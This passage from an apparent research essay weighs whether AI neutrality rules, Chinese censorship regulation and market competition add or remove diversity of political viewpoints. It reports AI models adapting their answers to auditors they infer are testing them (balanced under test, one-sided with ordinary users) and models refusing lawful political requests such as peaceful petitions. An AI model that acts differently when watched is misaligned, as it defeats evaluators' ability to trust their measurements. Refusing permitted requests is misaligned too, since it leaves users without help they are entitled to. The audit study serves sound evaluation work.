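If every developer met the same neutrality standard, assistants would differ less, but each answer might present more views. Suppose a city has four assistants, and its residents hold four positions on car-free streets: broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, no change, and letting cars back in. In a partisan market, each assistant recommends a different position, so a resident has to ask all four to hear every view. In a neutral market, every assistant presents the first three positions and leaves out letting cars back in. A resident then hears three positions from one assistant, but won't hear the fourth by asking more of them.

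For someone who consults only one assistant, the neutral market is clearly better because the assistant leaves the question open for the user to decide. This matters more if a partisan assistant can change people's minds, and there is some evidence that it can. The Hoover Institution describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher, lead author of the paper on political neutrality, in which 300 people talked to language models without being told about any bias. Slanted models changed some participants' minds on certain issues, though people who knew more about AI seemed harder to sway.

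Balance may be most valuable where voters have little other information, since a voter who has never heard of either candidate in a judicial race is poorly placed to notice that an assistant favours one. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that politics came up in about 10% of US Claude conversations on Election Day. Most of these users wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding how to vote.

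This gain depends on neutral answers containing more views, and the evidence that they do is weak. Westwood and his co-authors found more ambivalence, but an answer consisting only of "it depends on your values" is ambivalent but contains no viewpoint. Most answers in Anthropic's test didn't acknowledge the other side. Neutrality rules could therefore remove the differences between assistants without adding many views to any one answer.

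One argument against a shared standard of neutrality is that every assistant inherits the same decision about which views a balanced answer includes. OpenAI took many of its evaluation topics from the platforms of the two major American parties. Anthropic's paired prompts set one political perspective against its opposite, mostly on current American issues. Neither design gives a developer much reason to include a view that both parties reject, since a model could get a perfect score without mentioning it. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about lock-in, because beliefs that both parties share are the most likely to go unchallenged.

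When companies share a standard, mistakes in it are also harder to notice. If one company wrongly treated an open question as settled, a user might learn otherwise from a rival, but if all of them did, every second opinion would seem to confirm the mistake. Balanced answers also present every argument second-hand, and Mill thought this tended to weaken arguments.

So far, the tests have left room for real differences between models. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, but other versions of Grok were clearly to the right of rival models in the Swedish writing tasks and in role play. This evidence is only suggestive, since the versions differ, but it makes sense because treating matched requests equally doesn't determine what a model writes when a request names no side.

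The market may not settle on a common standard. Several participants at the Hoover conference thought a marketplace of models with different political values was more likely, with companies showing users a menu of models and their measured slants. They accepted that this risked echo chambers, but thought it better than a few AI companies imposing their own political beliefs on everyone. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh added that a law requiring neutrality would probably violate the First Amendment. But Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that competing viewpoints could produce either a healthy range of informed opinion or a media system that billionaires control.

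A common neutrality standard probably helps on balance when the main positions on a question are already well known, because each user sees more of them. It is more likely to do harm when the usual list of positions is incomplete, because every assistant then leaves out the same ones.

### Checking what neutrality adds and removes

An assessor can measure this trade-off by recording which positions each assistant's answer presents, then reporting the average number per answer and the total number of distinct positions across all assistants. In the car-free example, the partisan market scores 1 and 4, and the neutral market scores 3 and 3. The list of possible positions should come from people with a stake in the question, including some whose views no major party holds. Repeating the count after a company changes its neutrality policy would show whether its answers present more positions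 than before or have merely stopped favouring one.

Counting the positions an answer mentions can make it look more balanced than it is, because half a sentence on one position counts as much as three paragraphs on another. One remedy is to test for an aim Anthropic itself has set, that each side should recognise and support the description of its views. The assessor can ask people who hold each position whether the answer states their case as they would.

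The way an assessor asks can also affect the result. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard questionnaires partly measure how models adapt their answers to the person they infer is testing them. An assistant might give a balanced, careful answer to an obvious test and a one-sided answer to a shopkeeper who complains about lost parking. The assessor should therefore phrase the questions as different kinds of residents would, although questions from invented residents may still sound like a test.

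## Chinese and Western models as two blocs

The American neutrality rules cover only what federal agencies buy. China's rules cover the assistants that companies offer to the Chinese public, and they are much more specific about what answers must leave out. If rules like these shape models, Chinese and American assistants should disagree, which would add to viewpoint pluralism. But users could end up with two blocs, with the assistants within each bloc all answering alike.

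### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the government makes companies do the censoring, as it already did with social media. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can fine or shut down companies that don't comply.

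Technical standards turn these principles into a test. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, reports that a company must submit 2,000 test questions. Its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or staying within approved limits, and may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass while refusing many reasonable questions on related subjects. By November 2025, 611 services had completed registration.

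The regulator also checks models after launch. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had improved its blocking of politically sensitive material. The rules therefore affect both what a model learns and what it may say. All companies must avoid the same subjects, but they have some choice over whether their models refuse, change the subject or repeat the official position.

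### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media.

Baichuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The groups overlapped more on accuracy. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Such an answer does more harm than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal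 at least knows to look elsewhere.

Censored training text could explain some of this, because the Chinese web contains little about many of these events. If so, asking in English should remove most of the refusals. The models did refuse less in English, but the language mattered much less than where the developer was based. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to be the main cause.

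The study still can't show that the regulations caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, but its academic origins may also have made it more open. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025. Pan and Xu also accessed the models through developer interfaces, and the public apps can be stricter. Ernie Bot's app, for example, sometimes deleted a whole conversation after a sensitive question.

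### The same request in different places

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Their first comparison shows how much a claim about two blocs can depend on which models represent them. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests than for the non-political ones.

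About 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least this large, so this apparently large effect could be due to chance. The difference also disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 lawful, peaceful requests about policies such as pension reform. Matching versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

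| Place in the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A democracy elsewhere | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada. When the request named Chinese cities instead, it declined to help and pointed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the difference.

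The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse when the user wanted to organise other people. They refused 65.7% of requests to organise against the government's policy and 41.7% of requests from users working alone to write or research something critical. For requests that supported the government, the rates were 53.7% and 23.6%. The gap was only 8 points for similar requests about non-political community activities, so the models weren't simply avoiding anything that involved a group.

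This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to organise. The models seem to follow the same pattern, but they refuse more criticism than those findings would predict. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled solitary criticism as not an attempt to organise anyone 95.2% of the time, so confusion between the two doesn't explain the extra refusals.

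The Chinese models also withhold help from government supporters who want to organise, so they restrict collective political activity as well as dissent and aren't simply partisan. The American models had a weaker version of the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't show why either group has it.

### Which topics divide the blocs

Refusals show what a model avoids, but not which opinions it expresses. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then asked the same model, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. Asking a model to "Tell me about" a person is closer to ordinary use than giving it an opinion survey.

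American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the language and the developer's country, so it can't show how much each contributes. Two blocs are also too few to describe these results, because models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from what each model considers neutral.

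In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) separated the effect of the language a model writes in from the effect of the country it comes from. They had two American and two Chinese models write texts on 60 political issues in both English and Chinese, and used another model to record which side each text took. The table shows how often texts on China-related issues gave only the side favourable to China.

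| Model | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 | 6.3% | 29.5% |

In English, Alibaba's Qwen was no more one-sided than the American models. GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable texts about twice as often in Chinese as DeepSeek did in English. Across all 60 issues, changing the language had slightly more effect than changing the developer's country, with an average divergence of 0.066 compared with 0.056. The measure is 0 when two sets of answers take each side at the same rates.

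The blocs differed most on Chinese government policies that foreign governments criticise, such as the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet and cyber-espionage. The Chinese models were also more critical of the United States over its influence in Latin America and its policy on Taiwan. On these questions, a Chinese model can give a Western user criticism that an American model plays down. But Lim and Röttger chose the issues from American news about China and Chinese news about the United States, where disagreement is most likely.

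Elsewhere, national origin makes much less difference. American and Chinese models were almost equally conventional in the One-Word Census, and The Economist found that a model's developer was a poor predictor of its values. DeepSeek wrote about Swedish politics much as Claude did.

The exception is that some Chinese models bring China into sensitive questions about other countries. CEIAS asked four of them 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon began praising the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much or all of the answer at these rates:

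| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The figures cover only the worst topics; questions about food, geography and education mostly got ordinary answers. CEIAS asked each question once in each language, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through a service that sends requests to different hosts. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the differences between the models are very large.

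### Variation inside each bloc

The four models in the CEIAS test came closest to acting as a bloc on questions about Taiwan. Even when asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Qwen's answers about Taiwan failed 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% for GLM. Qwen was the strictest model on this subject, although it usually inserted little about China.

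On other sensitive subjects, Chinese models can differ as much as any two American ones. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models in English to write social media posts based on 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows how often selected models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

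| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |

GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more willing to write these posts than GPT or Claude. A sharp division between Chinese and Western models would therefore appear if DeepSeek and Kimi were the only Chinese models tested, but not if GLM were the only one. GLM may be less open in Chinese, since an earlier version did much worse in Mandarin than in English on the CEIAS test.

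Buyl and colleagues also found that models from the same country differed in their political values. Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those associated with central planning. The researchers suggest that Alibaba was building for an international market and Baidu for a domestic one. Among the American models, Claude and GPT were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In the later Swedish study, Grok stood apart from the other three, so these positions can change within a couple of years.

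### State media in American models

The blocs also influence each other through training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies published in *Nature* that May. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched newspaper articles following Chinese government scripts or articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

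About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

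The researchers couldn't inspect OpenAI's or Anthropic's private training data, so they gave the companies' models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases, or copies of them, were in the training data.

Waight and colleagues gave a Llama model additional pretraining to test whether such text changes its answers. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment probably exaggerates the influence a few thousand articles would have in a commercial model's training, because recently added text affects a model more.

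Commercial models nevertheless behaved as expected from the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

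Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's media were, the more a model's answers in the local language favoured that country's government compared with its answers in English. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time for countries with the tightest media control and 54% of the time for those with the freest media.

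Those models are obsolete, so the researchers repeated the tests on recent ones. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern across 38 countries and that their other findings also held.

Countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, so the comparison across countries can't establish the cause by itself. The pattern remained when the researchers compared local-language answers with Spanish or Chinese ones rather than English ones, which counts against the explanation that English-language writing is unusually hostile to authoritarian governments. Together with the training experiment, this makes state media a likely cause, though probably not the only one.

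For someone in Turkmenistan or Vietnam, this weakens the protection that having several American assistants might provide. Claude and ChatGPT may have been trained on the same controlled press coverage of the country's politics. Asking one assistant in two languages could reveal more disagreement than asking two assistants in one language, but only to people who can read both languages.

### Refusing to criticise governments

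American models' refusals may also reflect other countries' limits on speech. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of those places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish political criticism. The models refused 34% of the requests about those five and 14% of the requests about the freer ones.

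American models vary widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive countries and 16% of those about the freer ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand.

A model may refuse to write a flyer against the Thai king because someone handing it out could go to prison. Some answers mentioned such risks, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where no such law applied, so any refusals made for this reason also restricted people who were in no danger.

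The Board can't say whether the cause was training text, safety training or a deliberate rule. But Liu and colleagues, who used different requests and mostly newer models, also found American models less helpful with political activity in China. This agreement makes it less likely that the Board's result came from how its requests happened to be worded. People who want to criticise a repressive government may therefore get less help from both blocs, although some American models will still help with requests that others refuse.

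### Western products built on Chinese models

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models. A Western company that builds on one and runs it on its own computers inherits what the model learned in training, but not the filters that the original developer runs on its servers. Quelle and colleagues found that such a filter on Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 requests involving claims critical of China before the Kimi model could answer.

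Hosting a model in the West doesn't remove restrictions built into it. The Oversight Board accessed two DeepSeek models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly in the United States, with the optional safety filters turned off. The models still refused 30% and 35% of the requests about restrictive countries. Llama refused about as often, so these figures alone don't show that the restriction is distinctively Chinese. CEIAS cites more direct evidence from the study R1dacted, which found censorship in a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers ran themselves.

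Users may not expect political restrictions in a product built on a Chinese model. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. When they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. CEIAS reports that security researchers at CrowdStrike found more serious flaws in code written by DeepSeek-R1 when the request mentioned a sensitive subject such as Tibet.

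A Western company can retrain the model it downloads, as researchers did to make a small Qwen model more even in tone. But a company selling a tool for geologists has little reason to look for missing political facts. None of these studies tested Western companies' finished products, so they don't show how often companies make such corrections.

Nationality is also a poor way to count independent sources because developers reuse models across borders. An American assistant may be built on Qwen or, like OLMo, trained partly on Chinese models' answers.

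### Checking whether origin adds a viewpoint

An assessor should compare the gap between Chinese and Western models with the gaps within each group, then repeat the comparison leaving out one model at a time. If the difference depends on one or two models, the assessor should name those models instead of describing two blocs.

The assessor should make each request in matched versions. For car-free streets, the assessor could ask for help organising petitions for and against the policy in Chengdu, Lyon and an invented city, with each request made in both Chinese and English. Each model would also write an article about the policy, because whether it helps with a petition doesn't show which arguments it would present. With an open-weight model, the assessor should test both the developer's service and a downloaded copy.

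Counting only outright refusals can make a model look more open than it is. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models avoided the task without refusing in 2% of their English answers and 23% of their Chinese answers, for example by sending the user to official channels. Someone who reads the language needs to check whether the answers provide what the user asked for.

The choice of topics can also determine whether a study finds two blocs, since the models will tend to divide on questions about Taiwan and Tibet but not on questions about food. Even a real division may add less diversity of viewpoint than it seems to. If ten American models give the same account of a protest and ten Chinese models refuse to discuss it, a user who consults all twenty still gets only one account.

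## Whether market incentives reward different viewpoints

Chinese law deters companies from offering some viewpoints. In many other countries a company may offer almost any viewpoint, so the range that users get depends largely on what is profitable. Economists have studied this question for almost a century, using the examples of shops, radio stations, newspapers and now AI models. In some of their economic models, competition makes rivals more different, and in others it makes them more alike.

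### Shops and radio stations

In *Stability in Competition* (1929), Harold Hotelling imagined two sellers on a street, each trying to be the nearest shop for as many customers as possible. If the street is 100 metres long, customers live evenly along it and prices are equal, shops at 25 and 75 metres each get half the customers, and nobody walks more than 25 metres. But the seller at 25 metres can move to 70 and become the nearest shop for 72.5% of the street. The other seller then has the same reason to move, and the moves stop only when both shops are in the middle, where some customers have to walk 50 metres. Hotelling thought a similar incentive made rival political parties sound alike.

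Fifty years later, Claude d'Aspremont and other economists showed that the result depends on prices. Identical shops side by side have to undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so sellers who set their own prices may gain by moving apart. Assistants with free versions compete less on price, which weakens this reason to differ.

Peter Steiner's *Program Patterns and Preferences* (1952) models radio listeners as groups with separate tastes, rather than as people spread along a street. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 listeners want pop music, 200 want news and 100 want classical music, and that people listen only to what they want. Stations with the same kind of programme split its audience equally. A lone station plays pop and gets 700 listeners. A second station also plays pop, because half of 700 is more than 200, and so does a third, which gets 233 listeners. A fourth station chooses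 news, because it would get only 175 listeners by playing pop. No station has a reason to play classical music until the eighth, which would get 100 listeners with pop, news or classical.

A company that owned all three stations would offer all three kinds of programme, because three pop stations would only take listeners from one another. It would reach 1,000 people instead of 700. This advantage of a single owner disappears if the news and classical audiences would settle for pop, because the owner could then close two stations to save money.

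### Slant and accuracy in news

People may want news, unlike music, to be true, to agree with them, or both. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. In their model, when readers disagree, rival papers target different groups and slant in opposite directions, and someone who read them all could still piece together an accurate account. When readers share a belief, every paper slants towards it, and competition only lowers prices.

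The second half of that result is the more troubling one for anyone worried about lock-in. Hardly anyone questions a locked-in belief, so a company that challenged one would annoy nearly all its customers.

Slant can pay even when readers want nothing but the truth, as Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true and thinks a new source is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or useless, meaning no better than a coin toss. If the source confirms the claim, the reader should become 62% confident that the source is excellent:

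(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

If the source denies the claim, the same calculation with 0.2 in place of 0.8 gives only 29%. A source that wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to repeat what people already believe, even when it knows they are wrong. This incentive is weaker when readers will soon learn the truth, as with a weather forecast, and independent rivals can also weaken it by exposing mistakes. It is strongest on questions that nobody can check for years.

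In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro also measured slant in practice, by comparing the wording of American newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant between papers, and who owned them explained far less. Most American newspapers served a single city, so following local readers made papers in different places differ. The main AI assistants each serve many countries, so following their users gives them less reason to differ from one another.

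### When standing out pays

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studied people who use AI to make competing content, such as advertisements or stories. In the simplest example, two people each choose between writing something worth 3 (say, a thriller) and something worth 2 (a romance), and they split the value if they choose the same kind. If both always write thrillers, each earns 1.5, and either could earn 2 by writing a romance.

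Suppose the rival writes a thriller with probability p. On average, a thriller then earns 3(1 − p/2) and a romance earns 1 + p. These are equal when p is 0.8. At equilibrium, where neither writer can gain by changing strategy, both therefore write thrillers 80% of the time. If both did so only 60% of the time, their books would differ more often, and the total value of the books would average 3.8 instead of 3.6. Raghavan proves that in this kind of market, more competitors bring more variety, but always less than would be best overall.

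The number of competitors can also change which AI model is worth using. Raghavan had six small models play a version of Scattergories, in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S and lose points when others give the same answer. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%, so a lone player should choose Llama. In larger simulated games, most players did better with Phi because it could produce a wider range of valid answers.

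These rewards exist only where an answer becomes less valuable when other people get the same one. A job applicant is worse off if others send the same letter, but someone who asks whether car-free streets hurt shops loses nothing when a neighbour gets the same reply. Raghavan's model therefore gives more reason to expect variety in the slogans AI models write than in the beliefs they express.

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, found a reason for rivals to differ that doesn't depend on novelty. In their model, firms make predictions about users, such as which product will suit them. Each user picks at random among the firms whose prediction is right for that user, and picks none if all are wrong. With two firms, a firm's market share is

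½(a + δ)

where a is the share of users for whom its prediction is right and δ is the share for whom only its prediction is right.

Suppose model X is right for 80% of users and model Y for 70%, including 15% for whom X is wrong. If two firms both offer X, each gets 40% of users. If one switches to Y, the less accurate model, it gets the 15% for whom only Y is right and half of the 55% for whom both models are right, or 42.5% in total. Its rival's share also rises, to 52.5%, and the share of users who get a correct prediction from at least one firm rises from 80% to 95%. Einav and Rosenfeld prove that two firms choosing between two models will choose different ones whenever the gap in accuracy is no more than a third of the share of users for whom exactly one model is right. Here the gap is 10 percentage points and the limit is about 13.

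The model assumes that users can tell when a prediction is right for them. People can judge a film recommendation that way, but most can't judge an account of what caused a war. If they reward agreement instead, the formula still works when "is right" is replaced with "agrees with the user". An evenly divided public then gets two partisan assistants. But if 95% of users hold one belief, a firm that contradicts it gets 5% of the market, while one that joins its rival in affirming it gets 47.5%, so neither firm challenges the belief.

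### A better model that leaves less choice

Many people use AI through products whose makers didn't build the model. For example, the design service Canva licenses models from other companies. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) analysed such markets, assuming that each platform picks one model and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by how well its model suits them.

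In their main example there are two platforms and two equally large groups of users.

| Model | Score for group A | Score for group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Model 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.840 |

At first only Models 1 and 2 exist. If both platforms offer Model 2, they split the users and each earns half of 0.825, or about 0.41. A platform that switches to Model 1 wins all of group A and earns 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. Its rival keeps group B and earns 0.40, more than the 0.31 it would get by also offering Model 1. The market therefore settles with each platform offering a different model, and users get an average score of 0.85.

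Then a developer releases Model 3, which has the best average. If both platforms adopt it, each earns 0.42. A platform that went back to Model 2 would win only group B and earn 0.40, and one that went back to Model 1 would win nobody, so both stay with Model 3. Group A gains 0.01, group B loses 0.03, and the average falls to 0.84. Users would do best, at 0.855, if one platform offered Model 2 and the other Model 3, but the platform offering Model 2 would earn less than it does with Model 3.

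The loss is tiny and the scores are invented, so the example proves only that a better model can reduce both choice and welfare, not how often this happens. In simulations with image generators, Wei and colleagues found that a new model increased diversity when it served different tastes from the existing models, and reduced it when it was a strong substitute for the leading model.

Group size also matters. If only Models 1 and 2 existed and group A made up less than about 46% of users, both platforms would choose Model 2. Group A would then lose the model that suits it best, much as Steiner's minority listeners did.

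Real platforms can let users choose among several models, which makes this outcome less likely. The analysis applies most directly to products that run on one model and give users no choice, as a bank's help desk might.

### Opposing biases can cancel out

Competition could also protect users when every provider wants to mislead them, as long as the providers want to do so in opposite directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug.

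To see when this works, write each party's interests as a pair of numbers. One is the weight on patients recovering, and the other is the weight on selling drug A instead of drug B. The doctor's interests are (1, 0), company A's are (1, 1) and company B's are (1, −1). Half of each company's interests adds up to the doctor's:

½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (1, 0)

In general, the condition is that a weighted sum of the providers' interests comes close to the user's, with no negative weights:

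u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

Here u is the user's payoff from each possible outcome, Uᵢ is provider i's payoff, each weight wᵢ is zero or more, and c is a constant. The non-negative span is the set of all sums with such weights.

Now suppose both models come from businesses that profit from drug A, with interests (1, 1) and (1, 2). Any sum with no negative weights that gives weight to recovery also gives weight to selling drug A. Reaching the user's interests, (1, 0), requires 2 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, 2), which has a negative weight. Adding a hundred providers with interests between those two wouldn't help, because the providers' interests have to lie on opposite sides of the user's, not just differ from one another.

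A short proof shows that the condition protects the doctor. Any provider could switch to telling the doctor everything relevant, and the doctor would then make the best choice, whichever provider switched. At equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each does at least as well from the doctor's current choices as from the best ones. When the providers' payoffs are added using the weights above, their sales interests cancel and only the doctor's interest remains. The doctor therefore does at least as well now as with full honesty. If the weighted sum matches the doctor's interests only to within an error of ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

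Collina and colleagues proved a similar result for users who try every model and then commit to the best one, which is closer to how people choose a subscription. Both results assume that users understand how each model behaves and make the best use of it. Competition also can't reveal information that no provider has, such as a side effect missing from every model's training text.

The theorem promises good decisions, and it doesn't promise different viewpoints. At equilibrium every provider might give the doctor the same honest answer.

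Every company that sells assistants gains when people rely more on assistants, so the providers may all lean the same way on whether schools should use chatbots, like the two businesses that profit from drug A. The condition is more plausible for party politics, at least for users whose views lie between Grok's and those of its rivals.

Collina and colleagues tested the idea with opinion polls and found that a weighted mixture of models matched people's answers better than any single model did. This is weak support, because a mixture fitted to the answers can't do worse than the best single model, which it could give all the weight. Only the size of the improvement is informative. A model's poll answers also may not reflect its developer's interests.

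### One model for everyone or one for each user

A provider with many users may want to inform some of them and keep others uninformed. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can treat each user differently with providers that must offer everyone the same model.

Suppose a traffic study would help both cyclists and shopkeepers make good decisions. Provider A gains 1 if cyclists learn about the study and loses 1 if shopkeepers do. Provider B's interests are the reverse. If each provider has a single public model, it would gain 1 and lose 1 by revealing the study, so neither has a reason to mention it. With personalised models, A tells the cyclists and B tells the shopkeepers, so both groups learn about it.

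Collina and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that each provider's interests can be divided up user by user, and that each user's interests are a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of the parts that concern that user. With personalisation, every user then does nearly as well at every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model that knew what all the providers know. With a single shared model, there can be equilibria in which users learn almost nothing useful.

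A shared model is safer if it meets a stricter condition, that enough providers have interests that are non-negative sums of their users' interests. Neither provider A nor provider B qualifies, because each gains when one group stays ignorant. In a test that treated demographic groups as users, the models fitted the stricter condition less well, with errors about 40% larger.

The result is unfavorable to open-weight models, which the analysis treats as shared because everyone downloads the same one. But the analysis doesn't account for users retraining the model, which is the main reason LeCun wants companies to publish model weights.

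The bigger difficulty is that the theorem assumes whatever users want is good for them. Personalisation helps users who want to decide well, but it also lets every provider agree with users who want agreement. For example, a shopkeeper could ask five assistants about car-free streets and have all five repeat the shopkeeper's own opinion.

### How the assistant market differs from the models

Besides using stylised numbers, these analyses leave out several features of the market for assistants, including the cost of entry. In the analyses by Raghavan, by Einav and Rosenfeld, and by Collina and colleagues, a firm can choose a different model without paying to build it. Suppose a developer spent $300 million on an assistant for one worldview and earned $60 from each subscriber after running costs. It would need 5 million subscribers to break even, so smaller groups would not get an assistant,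 even if they badly wanted one. Adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper and could serve a smaller group, though the new assistant would have the same gaps as the original.

Once a company has a model, it can add viewpoints cheaply with system prompts or light retraining. Like Steiner's owner of three stations, it can gain by serving minority tastes. But it has little reason to do so if those users would use its standard assistant anyway. Variety supplied by one company is also poor protection against a censor.

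Assistants are also general-purpose products, so few people choose one only for its views. In Einav and Rosenfeld's model, a specialist wins over the users that only it suits, but an assistant with an unusual viewpoint would lose many of the people who share it if it wrote worse code than its rivals. Companies can also stand out without answering disputed questions differently. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) lists ranges of models at different speeds and prices, bundled tools, support for media other than text, and behaviour such as caution or initiative.

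*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that invest in several skills and want to beat their rivals. In the model, developers that are equally good at improving each skill can end up with the same mix, while a lasting advantage in one skill can lead a developer to specialise.

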